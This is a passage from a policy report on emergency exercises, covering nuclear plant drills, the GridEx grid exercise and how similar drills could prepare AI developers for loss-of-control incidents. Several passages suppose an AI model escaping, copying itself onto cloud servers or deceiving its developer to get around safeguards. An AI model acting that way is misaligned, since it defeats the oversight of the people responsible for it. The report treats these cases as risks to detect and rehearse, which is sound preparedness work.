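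Participants' comments are more useful for improving the design of an exercise. The 2020 review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* describes tests of exercise cards with groups of different sizes. In a group of more than 40, most people only watched, and experienced staff gained little. This is a good reason to hold smaller tabletops, but it doesn't show that anyone would respond better in an epidemic.

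Testing people before and after training is better evidence than asking for their opinions. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises in emergencies* (2025) summarizes a study by Alim and colleagues that tested participants' knowledge before and after training, observed their skills in a disaster exercise with a checklist, and interviewed them. Participants were better prepared by the end. The team still called for separate evaluations of short-term and long-term programs, since a score at the end of a course does not show what people will remember two years later.

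Evidence from real emergencies is the hardest to find. *From Preparedness to Documented Operational Readiness* (2026) looked at public documents about health emergencies in Europe and recorded 21 observations on exercises, learning and recovery. Seven included evidence from a completed exercise, but only one from a real event. Some countries may have useful evidence they have not published.

### Why cause is hard to show

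Disasters are too rare for an easy comparison. Suppose exercises reduced the chance of a serious communications failure from 50 to 30 percent, which would be an excellent result. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, researchers would need about 93 real responses by organizations that had exercised and 93 by similar organizations that had not. No country has that many attacks like the one in Manchester, and the attacks would differ in ways that matter, such as the time of day and the number of people injured.

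Finding similar organizations to compare is also difficult. A well-run hospital may hold more exercises than a badly run one, but it probably also has better managers, newer equipment and enough staff to release some for training. If it then copes well with a disaster, the exercises may have contributed very little. Bias can also make exercises look ineffective, because a city that expects terrorist attacks may exercise more often and then face worse attacks.

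People's explanations also depend on how the emergency turned out. Responders tend to remember the drill that prepared them when a response succeeds, while investigators look for an ignored warning when it fails. Both explanations may be right, but neither Boston nor Manchester shows what would have happened without the exercises.

A government could get better evidence by choosing at random which cities hold an exercise this year and which wait until next year, so that every city still gets one. Before the second group's turn, evaluators would run the same unannounced drill in every city and measure, for example, how long the police take to alert the ambulance service. Comparing the two groups would show whether the exercise had improved performance in a realistic test. It would not show how many lives the improvement would save in a real disaster, but it would be much more informative than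 a satisfaction survey.

### Plans that mainly reassure

Some critics doubt that disaster plans are meant to work. In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke argues that organizations often write "fantasy documents" about disasters they have little experience with. These plans persuade the public, and often the organizations themselves, that someone has the danger under control. Clarke's examples include plans to clean up huge oil spills in Alaska, evacuate part of Long Island after a nuclear accident, and protect civilians in a nuclear war. Planners made these disasters seem manageable by comparing them to more familiar ones. Clarke did not think the planners were necessarily lying, since many believed in their own plans.

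The bus timeline for New Orleans fits this description fairly well. It set a precise number of drivers and a precise deadline, but the city had already told the planners that it didn't have the drivers. Exercises can make the problem worse, because an organization that has talked through its plan with 300 people may claim to have tested it. Planning for AI loss of control would be especially prone to this problem, since nobody has experienced a serious case.

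Defenders of planning reply that writing a plan is valuable even if nobody follows it. Officials meet the people they will need, learn what others expect of them and discover what they don't know. The response to Katrina offers some support for this, because responders used the medical staging areas and other ideas from a plainly incomplete draft plan. Government Executive reports that state and local officials defended the Hurricane Pam exercise for the same reason.

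An exercise can also show that a plan is a fantasy, as the July 2005 workshop did when participants learned about the missing drivers. Clarke's criticism is therefore strongest against exercises in which players assume that everything in the plan exists. A planner could guard against this by testing a small part of the plan in practice. Phoning 20 of the 1,200 drivers on a Sunday and asking them to report for work would have taken an afternoon and revealed more than another discussion of the timeline.

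### Which benefits have the best support?

There is good evidence that exercises find real faults. Documents from the time show that people in Louisiana and Manchester identified serious problems before the disasters there, so the evidence doesn't depend on what anyone remembered afterwards.

There is reasonably good evidence that participants gain knowledge and confidence in the short term, but it is unclear how long these gains last. In real emergencies, people probably also use the contacts and procedures they have practiced, as they did in Boston and during Katrina, though the evidence for this comes mostly from the responders themselves. Nobody has shown how many lives exercises save, or whether large exercises save more than small ones that cost much less.

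Finding a fault in an exercise helps only if someone fixes it. According to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service, the emergency services in Manchester set up a shared radio channel in May 2017, after the bombing, and their control rooms began testing it three times a day. In June they created a dedicated telephone line to the force duty officer. The services made both changes within six weeks of the attack, but they had already had a year since the Winchester Accord exercise to make them.

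## What changes when a regulator grades the exercise?

Officials in Louisiana and Manchester found serious faults through their exercises and did not fix them in time. The operators of American nuclear power plants are under more pressure. Every two years, federal inspectors watch them respond to a simulated accident and check whether they notice their own mistakes. The government can ultimately close a plant whose emergency preparations are inadequate.

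### From Three Mile Island to a license condition

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. Little radiation escaped, but officials gave conflicting advice about evacuation. After two days the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles to leave, but more than 100,000 people left. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, had not required approved state and local emergency plans for a plant to operate.

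In 1980 the NRC began requiring operators to submit these plans along with their own to get a license and to keep running. Under the current rule, section 50.47 of the federal nuclear regulations (eCFR, *Emergency plans*), the NRC may not issue an initial operating license for a power reactor without "reasonable assurance that adequate protective measures can and will be taken" in a radiological emergency.

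Appendix E to Part 50 of the same regulations requires each plant to hold an exercise every two years, with smaller drills in between. The graded exercise was originally annual. In 1992 the Virginia Electric Power Company asked the NRC to require it only every two years, arguing that the exercise was just one of many signs of a plant's readiness. The NRC agreed in 1996.

Plants also have to vary their scenarios. Over each eight-year cycle, the exercises must include:

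- an attack on the plant
- an accident that releases little or no radiation
- an emergency that starts at one of the two highest levels or reaches it rapidly
- the loss of a large area of the plant to fire or explosion
- outside responders working with the plant's own staff

The NRC grades the plant, while FEMA evaluates the surrounding states and counties and reports its findings to the NRC. FEMA's part of the program is voluntary for local governments. In 1983 Suffolk County, New York, decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to take part in planning. The power company then wrote its own evacuation plan, which Clarke later called a fantasy document. The NRC eventually licensed Shoreham in 1989, but by then the company had agreed to give up the plant, which had cost more than $5 billion and never operated commercially.

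### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose a nuclear plant is preparing for the exercise it holds every two years. The plant is invented, but the procedure is real. The plant sends the scenario to the NRC at least 60 days in advance. Under the NRC's instructions, reviewers check that the scenario makes physical sense. For example, radiation should not escape before the failure that releases it, and workers should have time to put on protective clothing.

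During the exercise, the operators work in a replica of their control room. At 9:00 their instruments show a leak in the cooling system. The plant's emergency action levels match instrument readings and other conditions to four classes of emergency: unusual event, alert, site area emergency and general emergency. The operators have 15 minutes to declare the right class and another 15 to notify the state and counties. They declare an alert at 9:12 and finish the calls at 9:24.

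By 10:30 the simulated reactor has reached a general emergency, and the plant's staff must recommend how to protect the public. They recommend evacuating the area downwind, but they use an old weather report and name the wrong towns. State and county officials then decide what to do, while FEMA's evaluators watch them prepare public warnings and arrange transportation for schools.

Afterwards, the plant's own evaluators write a critique. They record a slow telephone call but miss the error about the wind. NRC inspectors, who have watched the same events, compare the critique with their own notes. NRC's *Exercise Evaluation* (2026), the current procedure, allots 80 to 85 hours for the inspection. Under it, inspectors assess both how the plant conducts the exercise and whether it can find and correct its own weaknesses.

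If the plant's evaluators had caught the wind error, the plant would have had to correct it, but the error would not normally have become an inspection finding. Because they missed it, the inspectors can issue a finding. The NRC rates findings by color, from green for very low safety significance up through white, yellow and red. A critique that misses a weakness in one of the most important functions, such as recommending protective actions, can lead to a white finding.

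Having a regulator grade the exercise partly solves a problem with HSEEP, which is that hosts grade themselves. The plant's staff may face worse consequences for hiding a mistake than for admitting it, provided that an inspector saw it.

FEMA handles failures by local authorities differently. Its evaluators may let someone correct an error and repeat the task on the spot. If a failure casts doubt on the public's safety, the authority should correct it within 120 days, often by demonstrating the task again. Less serious failures can wait until the next exercise. If the NRC cannot conclude from the exercise as a whole that the plan would work or that plant staff have kept their skills, it can require a remedial exercise after consulting FEMA.

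### The drill performance indicator

Each plant also reports a Drill/Exercise Performance score to the NRC. The plant counts how many times its staff had to classify an emergency, notify the authorities or recommend protective actions in drills, exercises and real events over the previous eight quarters, and how often they did so both accurately and on time.

Score = (accurate and timely decisions ÷ all opportunities) × 100

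A score of at least 90 percent is green. Below 90 is white, and below 70 is yellow.

Suppose the imaginary plant's staff had 110 opportunities in ordinary drills over the two years and got 107 right. In the graded exercise they had ten more and got six right. The plant's score is 113 out of 120, or 94.2 percent, which is green. The staff could have missed nine of the ten and still scored exactly 90 percent.

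Pooling exercise results, as Jackson and McKay recommended, keeps bad luck in one exercise from deciding the rating. But a good pooled score can hide a very bad performance in the one exercise that outsiders watched closely, so the NRC needs the inspection as well as the score.

### What happens when a plant does badly?

Few nuclear plants do badly under NRC oversight. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the 95 reactors were in the highest performance category for 2025. The other five were in the second-highest because they had one or two problems of low safety significance to resolve. Emergency exercises are only a small part of these ratings, which cover all of safety and security, but no reactor was in a lower category for its exercises or any other reason.

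A plant with a white finding or score usually gets extra inspections, and worse results bring more. The strongest sanction is shutting down the reactor, which the NRC must consider if it decides that emergency preparations no longer provide reasonable assurance and nobody corrects the problem within four months.

The NRC came close to doing this at Indian Point, north of New York City. In May 1983 it voted to close the plant's two reactors unless officials quickly fixed gaps in the emergency plans. Rockland County was refusing to take part, and Westchester County did not have enough bus drivers committed to an evacuation. In June the commissioners voted 3 to 2 to let the plant keep running. They were evidently reluctant to close a working power plant over its emergency plans, but the threat got senior officials to work on the shortage of bus drivers, a problem that received much less attention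 in New Orleans in 2005.

### Do high marks mean that the plants are ready?

Nuclear operators can be expected to perform well because they train constantly on realistic simulators, their equipment changes slowly, and they practice the same few decisions dozens of times. The NRC credits them with strong operational practices in emergency preparedness and says several inspection areas produce very few findings.

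But plant staff also know the date of the exercise, and the people who write the scenario work for the plant. When the NRC revised the rules in 2011, it acknowledged that exercises had become predictable because they usually moved through the emergency classes in order and ended with a large release of radiation. The eight-year cycle therefore now includes accidents with no release and emergencies that escalate quickly.

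The cycle can make exercises somewhat predictable, because plant staff can work out what is left on the list as a cycle nears its end. The rules also do not set when in a cycle the simulated attack must take place. A plant could hold one at the start of one cycle and the next at the end of the following cycle, about 14 years later, although the NRC's instructions to reviewers discourage such long gaps.

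Critics have questioned the off-site exercises more sharply. In 2003 James Lee Witt, a former director of FEMA, reviewed the plans for Indian Point for New York's governor. He concluded that officials had built the plans around complying with regulations rather than protecting people, and that exercises were of limited use in finding the plans' weaknesses. That July, FEMA nevertheless found that the plans provided reasonable assurance. Both could be right about what each examined, because residents don't have to leave during an exercise, and officials can therefore meet all its requirements without showing that a real evacuation would work.

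The high marks are therefore fairly good evidence that control room staff can classify an accident and call the right people within 15 minutes. They are much weaker evidence that a county could evacuate thousands of frightened people. Surprise drills would help show how much the marks reflect competence and how much they reflect preparation for a known date. If staff did nearly as well in an unannounced drill on a Sunday night as in the scheduled exercise, advance notice probably wouldn't explain the high marks.

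### Lighter rules since 2023

The NRC is now reducing some of these requirements. A rule that took effect in December 2023 gave small and new types of reactor an alternative to the detailed requirements written for large plants. *Emergency Preparedness for Small Modular Reactors and Other New Technologies* (Federal Register, 2023) describes the alternative as performance-based, meaning that operators have to demonstrate an effective response in drills and exercises but have more freedom in how they achieve it.

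The 2023 rule also lets these reactors have smaller emergency planning zones, the areas where authorities prepare to act immediately, usually by evacuating people. A large reactor's zone extends about ten miles. If a small reactor's zone ends at its own fence, the NRC does not require a finding on the surrounding communities' plans, so FEMA's evaluation is no longer part of the licensing decision.

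In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in Executive Order 14300. The NRC (2026) announced a large package of proposed changes on July 1, 2026. *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the text of the proposal, would let all reactors choose the performance-based rules. Planning zones would generally extend between two and ten miles, and reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power could have a zone that ends at the site boundary. A new reactor next to an existing one could sometimes share the existing reactor's exercise instead of holding its own before starting up.

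The NRC has a reasonable case for this, since small reactors may release less radiation, and more slowly, and evacuations can injure people too. Another part of the proposal is harder to defend. It would end the requirement that operators have their emergency programs reviewed by people who are not responsible for running them. The NRC considers these reviews redundant with its own oversight, but it has just cut that oversight.

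NRC's *Staff Requirements* (2026) records that the commissioners approved those cuts on March 25. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) puts the reduction in inspection resources at about 38 percent for safety and 50 percent for security. Inspectors will check three areas of emergency preparedness, including how plants evaluate their drills, every two years instead of every year. The NRC also raised the threshold for documenting minor problems, so the number of findings may fall even if plants do not improve.

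Another change could make plants more honest. In January the commissioners decided that white findings a plant identifies itself would no longer count against its performance category, although inspectors would still follow up on them (NRC, *Staff Requirements*, 2026). This extends the logic of the exercise critique to the rest of the inspection program.

Security exercises are changing more radically. By law, each plant must face a simulated attack at least every three years, and until now the NRC has run these exercises with a trained mock attack force. Plants may now help write the scenarios. Morgan Lewis reports that after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will instead observe a single exercise that the plant conducts itself. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) adds that routine security inspections would fall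 from 287 hours a year to between 149 and 170. A plant that runs its own mock attack has less reason than the NRC to look for a way in that its guards have missed.

The inspection cuts have begun, but the July package was not due to become final until December 29, 2026, according to a timeline from the nonprofit Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026). In October, the NRC completed its first major reactor rule under the order. That rule lets companies use test data from government reactor projects in their license applications (gHale, 2026) and does not concern exercises.

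### Do AI laws require emergency drills?

Three sets of rules for frontier developers come closest to the nuclear requirements, and none requires an emergency drill. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to follow in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's binding AI Act.

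| Rules | Plans | Incident reports | Emergency drill |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large developers publish a framework that includes how they will identify and respond to critical safety incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers publish a similar framework | Within 72 hours | Not required |
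| EU code of practice | Signatories write a framework for assessing and reducing severe risks | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Not required |

Under the EU code, companies should test their security, for example by having people try to break in. This testing shows whether the defenses hold, but not whether anyone would know whom to call if they failed.

Incident reports cannot replace drills either, because they are written after something has gone wrong. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's escape that hurt no one would have to meet another part of the definition, for example if the model deceived its developer to get around safeguards in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

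SB 53 could still make some drills compulsory indirectly. Large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if they don't. A developer whose framework promised two loss-of-control exercises a year would therefore be legally required to hold them. But a developer could leave exercises out of its framework, or remove the promise later as long as it published the change and its reasons.

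The California Governor's Office of Emergency Services is a suitable agency to involve. It already receives developers' incident reports and helps coordinate the state's part in exercises at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. SB 53 doesn't tell the office to run or grade similar exercises for AI companies.

### What would carry over to AI developers?

Inspecting a company's own critique of its exercise is probably the practice that would transfer best to AI. An AI company's staff know their systems much better than any government inspector, so they will notice problems that an outsider would miss. An inspector who watched the exercise closely could still judge whether the company's account of it was honest and complete. The government could do this without publishing the details.

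Inspectors could also use a version of the drill indicator, counting how often staff recognized a simulated escape, notified the right people and ordered a halt within a time limit. Many small drills would give a company useful practice, but the regulator should report the exercises it observed separately from the pooled drill results, so that dozens of easy drills could not hide a bad result.

Other parts of the nuclear model, most obviously the license, have no equivalent in AI. American AI companies don't need the federal government's permission to train or run a frontier model, so no regulator can withhold it after a failed exercise. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market, but this is not the same as licensing a developer's internal work, where an escape might begin. Indian Point also suggests that regulators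 would hesitate to use such a power over a model that millions of people relied on.

AI also lacks agreed standards for a correct response. A nuclear inspector can look up which instrument readings call for a general emergency, but AI has no comparable list, or even an agreed threshold for declaring an emergency. If a developer's staff spent two hours investigating before they halted an agent, one inspector might praise their care and another might fail them for the delay.

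A regulator could start by grading the few steps that experts are likely to agree on, such as notifying the cloud provider once staff have confirmed that a copy of the model is running on its servers. Detailed standards for the whole response would be premature, because companies would train to meet them, and if the standards were wrong, every company would practice the same mistake.

Inspectors and facilities would also be a problem. The NRC stations at least two resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, who get to know its equipment and staff. None of the three sets of AI rules provides for anything like this. Nuclear operators can also practice on a simulator while the real reactor keeps running. Without a realistic copy of its monitoring and shutdown systems, an AI company would have to interrupt real work for each exercise.

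The eight-year cycle would be far too slow for AI. A developer might replace its models many times before it had practiced for every type of incident on the list. A cycle of one or two years would be more realistic, with an extra exercise whenever a major upgrade changes how staff monitor or stop the developer's systems.

FEMA's half of the work would be the hardest to copy. The outside responders for a nuclear plant are public authorities in a known area, and they usually agree to take part. The equivalent for an escaped AI model would be cloud providers and network operators, perhaps in several countries. A regulator with power over the developer could grade how quickly the developer called them, but would need separate authority to find out whether they responded.

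## What changes when industry runs the exercise?

American nuclear plants must hold exercises to keep their licenses. Hundreds of companies join GridEx, the electricity industry's exercise, although it is voluntary and no regulator grades it. GridEx has taken place every two years since November 2011. Over two days, utilities in the United States and Canada respond to the same simulated attack on the power grid. Executives and senior officials then meet to discuss problems that no single company could solve.

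### Who runs GridEx?

The organizer is the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. Its rules were voluntary in the United States until a blackout in August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people and led Congress to provide for mandatory standards in 2005. NERC now drafts the standards with the industry's help, federal regulators approve them, and a company that breaks them can be fined more than $1 million a day.

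NERC runs GridEx through its Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC), which utilities use to warn each other about cyber and physical threats. NERC keeps the center separate from its enforcement staff so that a utility can admit a weakness without risking a fine. NERC funds the center mainly through fees on the industry, which customers ultimately pay in their electricity bills. Utilities pay for their own employees' time in the exercise.

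NERC opens GridEx to the center's members and partners, including government agencies. Utility Dive reports that the center has also been recruiting natural gas, water and telecommunications companies.

Utilities have a practical reason to join GridEx, because NERC's mandatory standards require them to test their plans for responding to cyberattacks. Graham, head of security at the power cooperative Basin Electric, explains in *GridEx VIII* that taking part can help meet this requirement. The standard CIP-008 requires a test at least every 15 months, and CIP-003 requires one at least every 36 months. GridEx is voluntary, but a utility that skipped it would still have to hold some kind of test.

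### One attack, adapted by each utility

The two days of simulated attacks are called distributed play because everyone takes part from their own workplace. E-ISAC writes a common story and a list of injects. Planners at each utility then choose the injects that suit their equipment and rewrite them with local details.

A utility might suspect, for example, that its backup radios can't reach three remote substations. Its planner could take an inject about a telephone outage and set it at those substations. The players lose contact with them and have to send crews by road, which takes two hours. The company then buys better radios and tells E-ISAC only that utilities should test theirs, which helps other companies without revealing where the radios failed.

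Because of this privacy, a neighboring utility would not learn about the problem, even if it was counting on one of those substations to help restart its own system after a blackout.

Utilities can also choose how much to take on. Minnkota, a power cooperative, ran its largest GridEx yet in 2025 and included the local cooperatives it supplies. MEAG Power, a Georgia utility that has joined all eight exercises, held a tabletop that year instead (MEAG Power, 2025). For small utilities, E-ISAC introduced "GridEx-in-a-Box", with two short scenarios, one physical and one cyber, and prewritten injects. The cooperatives' national association, NRECA, offered its members a tabletop in which the injects arrived as online alerts, so a cooperative only had to gather a team and discuss them.

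The executive tabletop follows distributed play and deals with strategy and policy. Operators in a utility's control room can practice restoring power, but they can't decide when the government should step in or who may shoot down a drone.

### Who takes part?

| Year | Exercise | Organizations |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | GridEx I | About 75 |
| 2013 | GridEx II | 234 |
| 2015 | GridEx III | 364 |
| 2017 | GridEx IV | 450 |
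| 2019 | GridEx V | 526 |
| 2021 | GridEx VI | 293 |
| 2023 | GridEx VII | 252 |
| 2025 | GridEx VIII | More than 370 |

Sources differ on how many organizations took part in some years. On the opening day of the 2019 exercise, NERC announced a record of more than 425 organizations and said more than 370 had taken part in 2017. Daily Energy Insider's *Utilities to practice crisis response, address gaps in cybersecurity planning during GridEx* gives 450 for 2017, along with more than 6,500 people, up from 180 in 2011.

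The pandemic probably explains much of the fall in GridEx participation in 2021, but the number of participating organizations fell again in 2023, to its lowest level since 2013. RTO Insider's *NERC Flags Communication, Coordination in GridEx VII Report* notes that the number of individual players rose that year.

The 2025 exercise reversed this. The American Public Power Association reports that the number of participating organizations rose 48 percent. Michael Ball, who heads E-ISAC, told Utility Dive that small and medium-sized utilities made up about 70 percent of the increase, which would be roughly 80 organizations. SecurityWeek and others make a different claim, that participation by these utilities rose 70 percent. SecurityWeek attributes part of the overall growth to the new, easier ways to take part. The total is a poor measure of how much practice the industry is getting, because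 an organization counts once whether it holds a two-hour discussion or a two-day exercise with hundreds of players.

Most utilities still do not take part. The United States alone has about 3,000 utilities, many of them small, while the exercise's 370 participants also included Canadian companies and government agencies.

### The 2023 and 2025 exercises

In the 2023 executive tabletop, industry and government leaders faced a crisis that disrupted communications and electricity markets. Daily Energy Insider describes three recommendations that came out of it:

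- find ways to keep voice and data communications working
- improve procedures for operating when energy markets are disrupted for a long time
- improve coordination between federal governments and the industry in a large crisis

The second is less obvious. In much of North America, grid operators use market software to choose every few minutes which power plants should run. If the software stopped working for a week, the operators would need another way to choose, and the plants' owners would want to know who would pay them.

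The attacker in the 2025 exercise was Crimsonia, a fictional hostile country. Minnkota's *Controlled chaos* describes two kinds of malware, Icy Gunk and Group Think, along with misinformation, supply disruptions and saboteurs with chainsaws. The scenario also included a sporting event and military threats, according to RTO Insider's *GridEx VIII Highlighted Areas for Improvement* (2026).

NERC released its public report on March 2, 2026. The American Public Power Association says the report covers the scenario, participation, recommendations from both parts of the exercise, and planned improvements for GridEx IX in 2027.

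The recommendation that attracted the most attention was about drones. In one tabletop scenario, several drones attacked a nuclear power station and a transformer station. Unmanned Airspace's *NERC* reports that the attack led to extensive load shedding, in which operators cut off some customers to keep the rest of the grid running. Participants said that government agencies had issued varied guidance on drones, and that it was unclear which detection equipment they could legally use.

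They also had few ways to stop an attack. Federal aviation rules treat a drone like any other aircraft, so a utility that brought one down could face penalties. A NERC vice president told Utility Dive that utilities can deal with a drone only once it is safely on the ground, "which is often too late". NERC asked the American and Canadian governments to work with the industry to identify technology that companies can legally use, make their guidance consistent, and explain what help companies could expect during an attack.

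### Did the 2023 recommendations lead to changes?

The follow-up to GridEx VII began well. Manny Cancel, then head of E-ISAC, told reporters that lessons are of no use "if we don't put them into practice". The center started work on an action plan. The executives met again in late March 2024 and agreed on the recommendations, some of which several companies had already begun carrying out. After TOPOFF 4, by comparison, just assigning the corrections to agencies took almost a year.

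The recommendation to improve coordination between government and industry is the easiest to trace into the next exercise, and it was at best partly carried out. Two years later, participants still did not know what help the government would give them during a drone attack. Even so, executives and officials may well have worked out whom to call in a crisis, while the rules on drones, which the industry could not fix by itself, remained as confusing as before.

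Congress changed the law in December 2025, a month after GridEx, and gave state and local police a framework for detecting and stopping dangerous drones. Utility Dive quotes an executive at an airspace security company who expects this to help utilities and local authorities work together. GridEx probably did not cause the change, since NERC had not yet published its report on the exercise. The new powers also belong to the police, so using them to protect a remote substation would require officers to get there before the drone.

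NERC had more success with a problem it could solve itself. After two exercises with lower participation, E-ISAC made it easier to join, and more organizations took part in the next one. FEMA also struggled with corrections that depended on other agencies, so the difficulty isn't unique to industry.

### Candor without grades

Nobody outside a utility grades its performance in GridEx. SANS's *Welcome to GridEx VIII 2025 Training Registration Page* lists the aims of the series as practicing the response to an attack, strengthening utilities' crisis functions and collecting lessons. Measuring anyone against a standard is not among these aims. Because every utility adapts the scenario, even E-ISAC would find it hard to compare one company's performance with another's, or with its own two years earlier.

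Local tailoring also makes it easy for planners to avoid exposing problems. The planner who doubted the radios could have set the telephone outage in a district where the radios worked. A nuclear plant has less freedom to do this because the NRC reviews its scenario beforehand.

The mandatory standards make up for some of this. After a test under CIP-008, a utility has 90 days to record what it learned and update its plan. That deadline is stricter than most federal agencies faced after TOPOFF 4, and NERC can fine a utility that misses it. However, the standard covers only cyberattacks, and a utility can comply by recording that it learned nothing.

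When an industry also writes the public report, it has an obvious reason to publicize the government's failings before its own. NERC's best-known recommendation from 2025 is directed at governments and resembles what the industry already wanted. The Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' association taking part in FEMA's 2026 exercise, told Utility Dive that it was seeking changes to let companies intercept drones over their property. The recommendation may still be sound, since utilities can't legally defend themselves against drones.

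In return, companies can be honest with themselves. A utility that expected a public grade would probably choose easier injects and send its best staff. GridEx also keeps experienced people. Jesse Sythe, who manages the program, coordinated five earlier exercises for a Connecticut utility's control center before he joined E-ISAC in 2022, according to Gate 15's *E-ISAC’s Jesse Sythe on GridEx, Resilience, Fromage, and MTV!* (2026). His job includes following up on recommendations. TOPOFF relied on a contractor for much of this experience.

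It is uncertain whether GridEx makes the grid safer. An Energy Department official told Utility Dive that past exercises had improved collaboration "in a very tangible way", but this is one participant's opinion. There is better evidence that GridEx gets hundreds of companies to practice regularly than that it shows how well they would respond to a real emergency.

### Could an AI industry body do the same?

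The obvious candidate to organize a similar exercise for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. This sharing is similar to part of E-ISAC's work.

Distributed play would suit AI developers well because each could adapt a shared scenario to its own monitoring and shutdown systems without describing them to anyone else. The Forum could write that scenario about agents that escape from a company's internal research. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also the largest American cloud providers, so a developer could practice asking one of them to suspend accounts. The Forum could start these exercises without a new law.

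An exercise run by the Forum would still lack much of what makes GridEx work. NERC's standards give utilities a reason to exercise even in years when they would rather not, while the Forum cannot require anything of its members. Those members also fund the Forum, so they could block a scenario they found embarrassing. NERC depends on industry fees too, but it has independent trustees and answers to federal regulators.

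Competition is another difference. Many utilities have a local monopoly, so they have little to gain from a neighbor's mistakes, which could also cause outages in their own area. AI developers compete for the same customers, employees and investors, and could use a rival's failed exercise to win customers. They have some interest in one another's safety, because a disaster at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. This might be enough to get them into the same exercise, but probably not to make them candid in front of each other.

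The small number of AI developers makes it harder to share lessons without identifying the company involved. When E-ISAC reports that "a utility" lost contact with its substations, it could mean any of several hundred. If the Forum reported that "a developer" took nine hours to notice an escape, engineers at competing companies might well guess which one, since there are only a handful. The Forum would have to publish vaguer lessons or wait until it could combine results from several exercises. Even utilities can't take legal protection for granted, since the law covering companies that share cyber threat information was due to expire in December 2026, according to *Electric utilities join industries urging renewal of cybersecurity information-sharing law* (Geller, 2026).

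A government could supply the missing incentive without running the exercise itself. It could require developers to test their loss-of-control plans every year, and accept participation in the Forum's exercise as one way to comply. NERC's cyber standards support GridEx in roughly this way.

NERC may soon have some authority over the buildings that house AI models. In October 2026, its proposed reliability standards for AI data centers and cryptocurrency miners moved closer to adoption, according to Utility Dive's *NERC advances AI, crypto reliability standards* (2026). They still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators, and would apply to sites that use at least 50 megawatts and connect to high-voltage lines. The standards are meant to keep the grid stable and don't cover what the computers run, but they would give NERC a good reason to invite data center operators to GridEx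 IX, for which registration is already open.

In one inject, a developer could call a utility at night and ask it to cut power to a data center where an AI system is out of control. The utility would have to work out whether the caller was genuine, whether the utility had the authority to comply, and which hospitals or water pumps were on the same line. It might also discover that cutting the power had achieved little, because the data center's backup generators could run the machines for another two days.

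## How can private firms take part without exposing their secrets?

An exercise to test whether a utility could cut power to a runaway AI system would need honest answers from the utility, the data center's owner and the AI developer. Each has information it would rather not share with the others or the government. The United States has been trying to bring companies into national exercises since the TOPOFF series, and it has several legal tools for protecting what they reveal.

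### Companies in TOPOFF 3 and 4

In 2005, 156 private organizations took part in the TOPOFF 3 exercise. Some of their representatives worked inside the federal center that deals with infrastructure companies during a crisis. They still concluded that the information they got from the government was "slow and of insufficient quantity", according to an early DHS account that the DHS Office of Inspector General quotes. Companies also had no clear way to pass on what they learned locally.

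Some of the trouble began early in planning, when the organizers did not consult companies enough, which left planners unsure which industries the exercise would test. Some planners also did not know which of two DHS operations centers companies should call. The inspectors also found that business associations might hold back information because their members feared others would misuse it.

The DHS Office of Inspector General recommended working with companies throughout the planning of future exercises, but their involvement seems to have got worse in TOPOFF 4. The exercise office had supported a working group for companies in TOPOFF 3, but two years later nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. Companies told the organizers afterwards that they should have joined earlier and that planners needed to explain each type of organization's role. Without that explanation, companies' expectations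 had differed from the government's.

Better secrecy laws would not have fixed any of this. But late recruitment would make confidentiality harder to arrange in an AI exercise, because a developer's lawyers would need time to negotiate what its staff could reveal. If the invitation came only a few weeks beforehand, the lawyers might well tell staff to reveal nothing.

### What the legal tools protect

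Suppose an exercise shows that a developer does not monitor one group of its AI agents. The company would want to keep this from journalists, competitors, attackers and people who might sue it, and no single tool protects against all of them.

Under a 2002 law, a company that voluntarily gives DHS information about the security of critical infrastructure can ask for it to be treated as **protected critical infrastructure information**. The company must label the material correctly. The government can't release protected information to the public, and if the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. Congress and criminal investigators can still see it, and a plaintiff can still obtain the same facts another way. It is unclear how much of a developer's internal research would count as critical infrastructure, although a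 cloud provider's data centers would have a stronger claim.

Under freedom-of-information law, federal agencies must release records on request unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers trade secrets and confidential business information, but it doesn't stop a court from ordering the company itself to hand over its records. Reports of real cyber incidents have broader protection. The US Code exempts them from federal, state and local disclosure laws, and submitting one does not waive trade secret protection or legal privilege. Nobody can sue a company for submitting a report, though victims of the incident could presumably still sue over the incident itself. Congress could use these rules as a model for protecting exercise findings.

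The **Traffic Light Protocol** is a set of color labels that show how far recipients may share information. Red means only the people in the conversation, amber usually means their organizations and clients who need to know, green means a wider professional community, and clear means anyone. Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee that the space industry's information-sharing center uses the protocol to control who sees its reports. The labels are quick to use and widely understood, but they are only a convention, and even a red label would not block a subpoena.

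**Non-disclosure agreements** are contracts, so a company can sue someone who breaks one. It may not recover much by suing, because a competitor that has learned about an unreleased model can't forget it. A court can also order people to testify about matters the agreement covers.

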